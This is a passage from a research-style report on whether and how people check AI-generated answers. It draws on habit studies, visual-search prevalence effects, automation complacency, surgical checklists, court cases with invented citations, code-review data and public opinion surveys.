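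*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four reported how long the habit took to form. Medians were 59 and 66 days, some averages were well over 100, and individuals took from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the median of 59 days, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. Across 12 studies, habit scores rose by 0.69 standard deviations, but that figure compares people with their earlier selves, and most of the 20 studies had a high risk of bias. An earlier review of exercise habits, which compared people with control groups, found a gain of 0.31.

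Singh and colleagues found that habits tended to be stronger when people had chosen them and practised them in a stable setting. Simple actions with a clear cue and an immediate reward did best. Checking a date is simple, but none of the 20 studies involved checking information, and the cue may not come every day. Participants in Lally's study repeated their action once a day. If repetitions matter more than days, someone who gets an answer worth checking twice a week would need 33 weeks to reach 66 repetitions.

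### If-then plans

Many people already intend to check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they checked it at least some of the time. But an intention such as "I'll be more careful with chatbots" doesn't specify when to be careful or what to do.

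An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, pairs a cue with a response, such as "If an answer contains a figure I will repeat, then I open its source." Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that such a plan creates a strong link between the two, so that the cue starts the action. It offers some of the benefit of a habit before one has had time to form.

Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). On average, the plans improved goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer analysed 642 tests in *The when and how of planning* (2025). Silicon Canals reports that the effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. At the lower end, the 74% falls to about 61%. Plans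 worked better when they had explicit if-then wording, when people had rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated.

These tests covered other goals, and there seems to be no published trial of if-then plans with chatbot users, so it is unknown how much the plans would help people check. A plan would at least need a visible cue, such as any date in the answer, because a wrong answer may not look doubtful. Kelley and colleagues' respondents disliked general warnings about AI mistakes and reacted better to guidance to check results, so they might welcome advice in the form of an if-then plan.

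### Checks that find nothing

The main obstacle to keeping up a habit of checking is that it rarely brings a reward, because most answers are right. If 5% of answers are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, one check in 25 finds an error, and a user who makes 66 checks has a 93% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% of answers are wrong, one check in 125 finds an error, and the chance of finding any in 66 checks falls to 41%. A user who keeps finding nothing may feel reassured each time, but could also reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

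People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they keep looking, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the images did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

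Trained professionals also show the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. They also list remedies that failed, such as showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at or making them wait before answering. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying people more for finding the rarer targets helped, but the reward affected performance less than the target's frequency did.

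Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. This suggests that they want stronger evidence before they report a target, and that they give up the search sooner. Someone checking a chatbot's answers for rare errors would likewise accept them more readily and check them less closely. Other misses may be slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that people sometimes get so used to pressing the "no target" key that they press it too soon. A user who has clicked "accept" on fifty good suggestions may well click it too soon on the next one.

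### Wandering attention and complacency

Attention also declines during a session, though breaks help people recover. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, reports that performance on very demanding monitoring tasks can fall within five to ten minutes. In a study of airport screeners with a high workload, the detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster.

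The decline in vigilance may matter less when people check chatbot answers than it did in the older experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A chatbot's answer also stays on the screen, so a tired user can return to it after a break.

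But people don't always notice that their attention has wandered. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

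Dewis and colleagues could not control whose mind wandered, so tiredness, for example, may have caused both the wandering and the missed targets. Searching for a T more than a thousand times is also duller than asking a chatbot about one's own tax return, so the experiment is a better model for an employee who reviews AI-written reports all day. If wandering attention is the cause, a resolution to be careful won't help much while the employee isn't thinking about the reports, but a cue that interrupts the work might.

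A third problem, automation complacency, is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. According to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. This is common in chatbot use, since people often turn to a chatbot to free up time for something else. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

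Practice may work better when it includes failures by the automated aid. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated plant with help from such an aid. Those who had seen it fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice, though still not always enough. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats handing the task back to the person from time to time as an established way to prevent complacency. Someone who uses AI to summarise reports could write every tenth summary unaided, which would also maintain the skill needed to judge the other nine. This example extrapolates from evidence about people monitoring machines.

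In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people who reviewed AI suggestions, attitudes towards AI predicted success better than demographics did. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that changing someone's attitude would make them a better reviewer.

### Planted errors

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports add artificial ones. The technique, called threat image projection, inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was artificial. Each screener therefore has something to find and receives a score.

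Screeners' scores for spotting artificial threats seem to measure a real skill. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. About 100 artificial threats per screener were enough for a reasonably reliable score, as long as the images weren't too easy. This supports using artificial threats to test screeners, but doesn't establish that they make screeners better.

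Laboratory experiments provide better evidence of improvement. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search, without feedback, for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. Presenting the extra displays in one batch or at random points made no clear difference. False alarms stayed very rare, so the students had become better at telling displays with a T from those without. They also took about 8% longer over displays without a T, a delay that would recur often for anyone checking mostly correct answers.

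An earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues had a less favourable result. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of common targets with feedback were the only one of seven remedies that increased the detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. The results probably differ because a T is unmistakable once seen, whereas a shape in a suitcase may or may not be a knife. AI answers contain both kinds of error. A wrong date is clear to anyone who has the right one in front of them, but deciding whether a summary is misleading takes judgement.

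How long the benefit lasts is less certain. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that after a set with many threats, newly trained screeners remained better at finding threats when they became rare again, but this was measured over one further set rather than months of work. Other remedies may also work as well as planted cases. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve cancer detection beyond what two readers achieved.

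Planted errors also need to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues asked participants to look for both a T and an O, the planted displays helped them more with whichever letter appeared in those displays more often. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. This suggests that planting wrong dates in AI outputs would help users catch other wrong dates, but do little to help them catch invented quotations.

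The largest recent application to AI users is *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), which studied 917 students in a programming course at the University of Auckland. The students wrote prompts for GPT-4o mini to produce code. Whenever the code was correct, the system tried to replace it with a version that contained a small, realistic bug. Students were more likely to edit the code themselves after a planted bug than after an error caused by their prompt, and their next attempt succeeded more often. Some said they had become more careful about checking.

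This shows that planted errors can work in an ordinary course, but it is weak evidence about vigilance. The students had read a warning that the code would probably contain mistakes, and automatic tests showed when it did. They practised finding and fixing a bug they already knew about, while a chatbot user has to suspect an error first. Nearly all the code they received was faulty, so they had little chance to practise accepting good answers.

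An employer could follow airport practice more closely by having the company's AI tool alter a figure in about 3% of its answers. Scoring individual employees would be slow, though a team could pool its results. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags contained artificial threats, so a screener would see 100 of them in about 3,450 bags. An employee who asks the tool 20 questions a day would need more than eight months to see 100 planted errors. The tool would also have to reveal each planted error before anyone could act on it.

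### Checklists

A checklist makes people check at a fixed point, however alert they are. The best-known evidence comes from surgery, and the results conflict. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals around the world. Teams went through it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The items included confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

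In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues found no such improvement. They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without changing what they did. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in a commentary on the Ontario results that the checklist had probably failed because people hadn't really used it. The province required hospitals to report how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it nearly always. Haynes's team introduced the list with training and local leadership, and observed whether care changed. The share of patients who received all six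 safety measures the team tracked rose from 34% to 57%.

The study designs may explain some of the difference too. Haynes and colleagues had no control hospitals, so other improvements, or staff knowing that researchers were watching, may have contributed to their large gains. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which miss many complications. Their results are compatible with a modest fall in deaths, but hardly with the fall of more than a third in complications that Haynes and colleagues found. A checklist probably helps when staff use it well, though less than the first results suggested, and ordering staff to use one may have no effect.

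An employer who adds a box marked "I have verified the AI's output" should therefore expect employees to tick it without doing much checking. It would be better to ask for something that requires a check, such as the address of the page where the employee found the figure. Kelley and colleagues mention several designs for AI tools that often improved measures such as error detection. One of them, by Laban and colleagues (2024), is close to a checklist, with separate steps for warning, verifying and auditing. These results don't show whether office workers would keep using a checklist after six months.

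### A routine that could become a habit

Suppose someone who writes with a chatbot at work adopts this plan: "If I am about to send or act on an AI answer that contains a date, an amount or a source, then I find that item on the website of whoever is responsible for it." The cue combines something visible in the answer with a moment that comes up every day. The response is a search that takes about a minute. If the item hasn't turned up after three minutes, the user leaves it out or marks it as unconfirmed.

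To see what the plan would achieve, suppose the user gets 100 answers a week and 20 of them trigger it. Two of these 20 are wrong, as are two of the other 80. A check takes a minute and catches 80% of errors. An error that reaches a colleague or customer takes an hour to fix, while an error in the other 80 answers, which include ideas and drafts, wastes five minutes.

| | Wrong answers | Time to check them all | Errors caught | Time saved by catching them |
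|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 answers that trigger the plan | 2 | 20 minutes | 1.6 | 96 minutes |
| 80 answers that don't | 2 | 80 minutes | 1.6 | 8 minutes |

The routine misses 2.4 of the four wrong answers but prevents about three quarters of the lost time. Checking the other 80 answers too would take ten times as much time as it saved.

The plan also makes the check more rewarding. Because it selects answers that are often wrong, about one check in 12 finds an error, and the user has roughly an 81% chance of finding at least one each week. At 20 checks a week, the user would reach 66 repetitions in less than a month. It is uncertain whether the check would be automatic by then, because Lally's volunteers repeated their behaviour once a day at a fixed cue.

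Other parts of the routine have firmer support. Trials of if-then plans show that linking an action to a cue helps people carry it out, though these trials studied goals other than checking AI outputs. The German trial found that searching for information about a claim slightly improves people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The choice of dates, amounts and sources as cues is a judgement about where errors are common and harmful, and the figures in the table are only illustrative.

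The cues also miss some answers that need checking. An answer that calls a mole harmless, or takes the user's side in a quarrel, contains no date, amount or source. A user who often asks about health could add a plan to call a doctor or nurse before acting on a chatbot's medical advice. But each extra plan is another thing to remember, and Wineburg and colleagues' classroom experience suggests that learning one routine thoroughly first is better.

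Automatic checking can also continue after a better model has made most of the checks a waste of time. A tally of checks and errors would help. At 20 checks a week, it would show within a month or two if the error rate for dates, amounts and sources had fallen from 10% to 1%. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence that tracking a behaviour makes it easier to repeat.

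## Records of real use: chat logs, search clicks, court filings and code review

Hardly anyone counts their own checks, but chat logs, browsing data, court decisions and software archives record some of what people do with AI output outside experiments. The main weakness of these records is that they seldom show whether an answer was right or whether someone checked it elsewhere.

### Checking inside a chat

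For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 for 11 kinds of skilled behaviour, such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or questioning Claude's reasoning. An AI model judged whether each behaviour occurred in each conversation.

In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced a document, a program or some other finished piece of work. Users gave fuller instructions in these conversations. For example, they were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points), question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points).

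One explanation is that work that looks finished seems not to need checking, which would fit the earlier experiments in which people trusted well-structured output more. Anthropic also suggests that an app's design contains few facts to check, and that people can test a program by running it, which leaves no trace in the chat. For the same reason, a voter who confirms Claude's date on the election office's website would count as not having checked it. Asking Claude to explain its reasoning does count as questioning it, although the explanation comes from the same model as the answer.

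Users who kept refining Claude's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't. Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation for this reason, but part of the difference is probably due to longer conversations giving users more chances to show any behaviour. Anthropic also excluded brief exchanges, so the sample would not include a voter who asked for one date and left.

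Anthropic was studying its own product and has an interest in finding that its customers use it well. The drop in checking runs against that interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. The sample covers only Claude users, who Anthropic thinks are more comfortable with AI than most people.

### Opening the cited source

Browsing data can reveal checks that a chat log misses. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes the searches of 900 American adults who let the centre track their browsing in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

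*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), an update by the same team, uses the same data and finds that the differences remain after allowing for the wording of the search and each user's habits. The team counted clicks on only the first three cited links, so the true figure may be a little above 1%. They also acknowledge that their data can't establish whether the summaries caused people to click less.

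A randomised experiment suggests that Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to outside websites. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had people install a browser extension for two weeks. It silently removed AI Overviews for 374 of them, while another 396 saw Google as usual. On searches that would normally have an Overview, removing it raised visits to outside websites from 0.38 to 0.61 per search and reduced the share of searches without any such visit from 72% to 54%. Both groups were equally satisfied with their searches, and over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure.

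Overviews led more people to finish a search having read only the AI's version. This doesn't mean that Overviews stopped people from checking, because someone who opens a page when there is no Overview is usually looking for an answer rather than checking one. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an Overview, people opened a cited source about three times per 100 such searches, which is more often than Pew found but still rare.

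Even these few clicks may not be a sign of doubt. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses how people used Asta, a set of AI tools that write reports on scientific papers. The average click rate on links was 5.5% in reports that an AI judge rated good and 3.8% in those it rated poor. If people clicked out of suspicion, the poor reports should have drawn more clicks, so they were probably clicking on papers they wanted to read.

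People open sources more often when they know they are in a study, so laboratory figures very likely overstate how often they do so at home. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened links about a quarter of the time. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, reports a rate of about 12% for ChatGPT. The tasks differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

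Skipping the source is often sensible. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 98,020 claims in Overviews with the pages they cited, and 4.1% conflicted with those pages. If opening a page takes 30 seconds and always exposes such a conflict, and the page is right, then by the rule for when to check, the click is worth making only if relying on a wrong claim would be worse than losing about 12 minutes. That is true of a registration deadline but not of an actor's age. The browsing studies do not report whether people click more when more depends on the answer, so we can't tell from them whether people are careless or selective.

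### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have unusually strong reasons to check AI outputs, because checking is their professional duty, their opponents have an incentive to look for mistakes, and judges punish mistakes in public. The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps an online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, most often a citation of a nonexistent case. The database had 2,334 entries in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

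Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the entries involve people who represent themselves. These people may not know where to look up a case, and they have no professional licence to lose. Only the minority of entries that involve lawyers are evidence about people with a professional duty to check.

The best-known case of lawyers citing decisions invented by AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research on a passenger's injury claim and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake decisions instead of correcting the record.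 He also ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a more recent Delaware case, a lawyer filed a brief that misquoted and misdescribed real decisions. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer had used AI to revise the brief and had not verified its citations. The day after his opponents pointed out the errors, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. According to Brinsa, the lawyer led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had rules on AI use and had trained over 200 staff, so lack of training was not the problem. He had to pay $2,500 personally.

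Such errors can also begin with an ordinary web search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, apparently after reading an AI response to an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

### What the number of cases can show

In the years after *Mata*, the database grew from 116 entries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) to about twenty times that number 18 months later. Far more people were using AI for legal work by then, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for invented cases. Either change would have raised the count even if each user checked as much as before, so the growth does not show that lawyers became more careless.

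The number of recorded court cases involving invented citations started to fall in 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, a rate of about 200 for the full quarter. AI use has probably not fallen, since Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If detection hasn't become worse either, the fall suggests that invented citations now reach the courts less often per use of AI.

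Some of the fall may disappear, however, as cases are added to the database late. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and gained 879 over the next six months. Going by the quarterly figures, only about 700 of those were new, so Charlotin probably added more than 150 older cases late. The latest quarters are likely to gain cases in the same way. Courts may also have stopped mentioning an error that no longer surprises them, which would lower the count even if people's filings had not changed.

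If the fall is real, it could be because people are checking more or because AI is inventing less. Charlotin mostly credits better models, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that OpenAI's models did not improve steadily at legal citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of them, significantly more than some earlier models. But OpenAI has since released several newer models, and many of the 2026 filings may have come from those. Even specialised tools that look up real documents had error rates of between 17% and 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

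Lawyers may also be catching more invented citations before they file. Software can now look up every citation in a draft, so a lawyer who runs it checks even the ones that don't look suspicious. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the trends for lawyers and for people representing themselves. If better models are the cause, the number of cases should fall by about the same proportion in both groups, but if penalties have made lawyers more careful, it should fall faster among lawyers.

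A count of court cases also misses the fabrications that nobody noticed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) offers a better measure from science, because it reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers that did not depend on readers complaining. By a conservative estimate, papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references, and journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of such errors. Researchers, like lawyers, are supposed to check their references, but they seldom have an opponent paid to find the false ones.

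### Who answers for an unchecked statement

Courts have treated invented citations as a failure of professional verification, as Blanchard and colleagues note, and have not accepted the tool's error as an excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), however, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's error. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount for bereaved relatives after travelling. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, so Air Canada had to compensate him.

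The difference makes sense, because in each case responsibility fell on the party better placed to check. A lawyer can look up a decision in minutes, and an airline knows its own refund rules. But neither ruling helps people who ask a general-purpose chatbot about somebody else's rules. Michigan's election office is not responsible for Claude's answers, and even if the voter could win compensation from Anthropic, it would not restore a lost vote, so the voter still has a reason to check, whoever is legally to blame.

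### Code review when AI writes most of the code

At software companies, a colleague usually reviews a developer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

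| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change, because the company as a whole now produced 3.1 times as many pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were now 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with written comments rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore commenting on more code in total, partly because there were more reviewers, but they could not keep up with the increase in pull requests. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

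The drop in review does not seem to reflect special trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

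Quality did not obviously fall with less human review. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. One possibility is that the automated reviewers caught most of what people would have caught, in which case it was sensible to let them do more of the work. Another is that the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects and reveals little about how easy the code will be to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and fewer people were looking. An AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

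The company's developers knew how to review code and were still doing it, but they ran short of time. Lessons in scepticism can't solve that problem. When AI multiplies the work to check, a team has to hire more reviewers, automate some checks or decide which changes most need a human reader.

### Whether penalties and exposure make people check

The court records offer little evidence that public punishment is enough to make lawyers check AI output. Willison expected the *Mata* story in 2023 to "inoculate a lot of lawyers", but two years later he called that assumption naive. Even having their own mistakes exposed doesn't always make lawyers check, as the Delaware correction showed. Masnick, on the technology site Techdirt, describes another group of lawyers who were caught citing invented cases in 2026 and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

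These cases are a biased sample, though. Lawyers who read about *Mata* and have looked up every citation since, or who corrected a brief properly, will never appear in Charlotin's database. Sanctions could therefore have prevented thousands of errors without leaving any record. The most direct test would be to compare similar lawyers in courts with and without strict penalties, but nobody seems to have done this.

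The lawyers who got caught more likely failed to think about the risk when it mattered than decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble. Suppose a model invents 6.57% of citations, as GPT-5.1 did, and its errors are independent. A brief with 15 citations then has about a 64% chance of containing at least one invention. If an invention has a one in ten chance of leading to a $5,000 fine, the expected fine is about $320, and looking up 15 cases might take half an hour. Most lawyers would find that worthwhile even without considering their reputation or their client. If they didn't check because they weren't thinking about the risk, larger fines would do little to change that.

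The laboratory results are consistent with this. Bonuses combined with immediate feedback made people reject more of an AI's wrong answers, while bonuses without feedback had much less effect. A court provides feedback late, if at all. A lawyer can cite an invented case, hear nothing about it and go on trusting the tool, as Jones and colleagues' students did without feedback. Unlike those students, though, lawyers can look up every case.

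Some courts now try to prompt lawyers to check their citations when they file. UNC Law Library describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers may come to sign such a statement without checking, as surgical teams in Ontario perhaps did with their checklists. Courts could instead require a link to each decision and have software open it. That would expose an invented case before a judge relied on it, and the lawyer would learn of the mistake within minutes instead of months. It would not catch a false description of a real case, as in *Leiske*, so somebody would still have to read the decision.

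## What doubt would require of a whole public

A court can order lawyers to verify what they file, but nobody can give that order to everyone who uses a chatbot. Surveys suggest that much of the public is already wary of AI, yet many people admit to using its output without checking it.

### Distrust alongside heavy use

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February. About half (49%) used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, when the question was slightly different, and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. But 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, although younger people use chatbots more.

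People also say they doubt the information itself. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, 9% were very or extremely confident that information from AI is reliable, while 49% had little or no confidence in it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that AI use was rising while trust stayed low. According to AI Directory (2026), 51% of Americans in that poll used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

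A 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66% of employees had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and that 56% had made mistakes because of AI. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, employees' use of AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while trust in AI tended to fall.

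Distrust and use go together partly because people distrust AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Euronews (2025) reports that people in the KPMG study doubted AI's ability to be fair and do no harm, but trusted it more to give accurate output. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll from October about the pace and control of AI. Someone can want AI development to slow down and still believe the facts a chatbot gives them.

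Another reason is that people find chatbots useful. In the Pew survey, 28% of adults said chatbots help them stay informed and 5% said the opposite. Only 49% used chatbots at all, so the 28% is more than half of users. An imperfect source can still be worth using if the alternative is a slow search or no answer.

People can report low trust in AI without doubting the right answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 49% trusted AI's information "only some of the time". That response could come from someone who sensibly accepts a chatbot's grammar corrections but looks up the deadlines it gives, or from someone who believes or rejects its answers according to mood. Another 27% hardly ever trusted it, which is too little trust if the best chatbots get only a few in every hundred everyday questions wrong.

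### Why survey answers about checking are weak evidence

Cawley (2026) claims in the headline of *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* that "barely any workers" verify the information AI gives them, but other surveys don't support such a broad claim. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, 35% of over 1,000 American workers said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, which suggests that most review it more often. Brightmine's *AI mistrust costing businesses £29bn* describes a British survey in which staff spent two and a half hours a week verifying or redoing AI's work.

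Much of the disagreement comes from the questions. The 66% in the KPMG study who had used AI output without evaluating it could include someone who skipped one check in a thousand, or someone who sensibly didn't verify a birthday greeting. Questions about trust vary just as much. O'Bannon (2026), in *Workplace Trust in AI*, reports that 97% of workers put human judgement first. Yet when the research company Charter surveyed 5,002 office workers, 16.3% of ordinary staff and 32.8% of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgement. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, points out that this survey didn't measure whether the executives follow AI's advice on important decisions.

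The word "check" is also vague. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports on a survey by the research company GWI in which some British business leaders used one AI to check another. They could truthfully say that they check, although the second AI may share the first one's mistakes. Other respondents may count rereading the answer as checking. The amount of editing doesn't show whether someone checked, either. Epoch AI found that workers used 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions, but a worker who looks up a figure and finds it correct would also leave it unchanged.

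Even with a clear question, people would struggle to remember how often they check. Douglas Parry, Brittany Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled studies comparing self-reported phone, internet and other media use with automatic logs, and found a correlation of only about 0.38 (*A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*). A one-minute search is probably harder to recall than an evening on the phone, and people who think they ought to check have a reason to overstate how often they do.

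Companies that sell AI tools commissioned some of these surveys. The figure of two and a half hours comes from UnlikelyAI, a technology company. Glean, which sells AI for workplaces, reports that its respondents spend 6.4 hours a week making AI usable. Glean's figure includes supplying missing context and rerunning prompts, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Both companies could benefit if employers believed that other AI products waste their staff's time.

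About three quarters of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they checked AI output at least some of the time, but in Pew's browsing data, people opened a source cited in a Google summary on only 1% of visits. Both findings could be accurate, since a person may check a work report but not a search result. A better survey would ask people about the last AI answer they acted on, including what they looked up and where. Researchers would then compare a sample of the replies with browsing records.

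In the AP-NORC poll, only 20% of people said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. If checking seems difficult, people will do less of it, even if they have plenty of doubt.

### What one check a week would cost

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them made one two-minute check a week, the total would be 40 million hours a week, equal to the working time of a million full-time workers. Each user would spend less than two hours a year.

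The value of the checks would depend on which answers people chose. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors. If people picked answers at random and 5% were wrong, they would catch 48 million errors a week, one for every 50 minutes of checking. If they picked kinds of answer that are wrong 10% of the time, they would catch one every 25 minutes. That much time is well spent catching a wrong registration deadline or drug dose, but not a wrong release year for a film.

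One check a week would still leave most answers unchecked. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues, reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If people still send that many, checking every reply would take each user 52 minutes a week and the whole public about a billion hours. Many replies, such as rewritten emails, would contain nothing to check, so much of that time would be wasted.

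The same 1.2 billion checks could come from 2% of users making 50 each. They would probably catch fewer errors that matter, because a careful person's fiftieth check goes to a much less risky answer than their first. The other 98% would also have no protection, since a check usually helps only the person who makes it. When people check for themselves, it is therefore better to spread the checks across many users.

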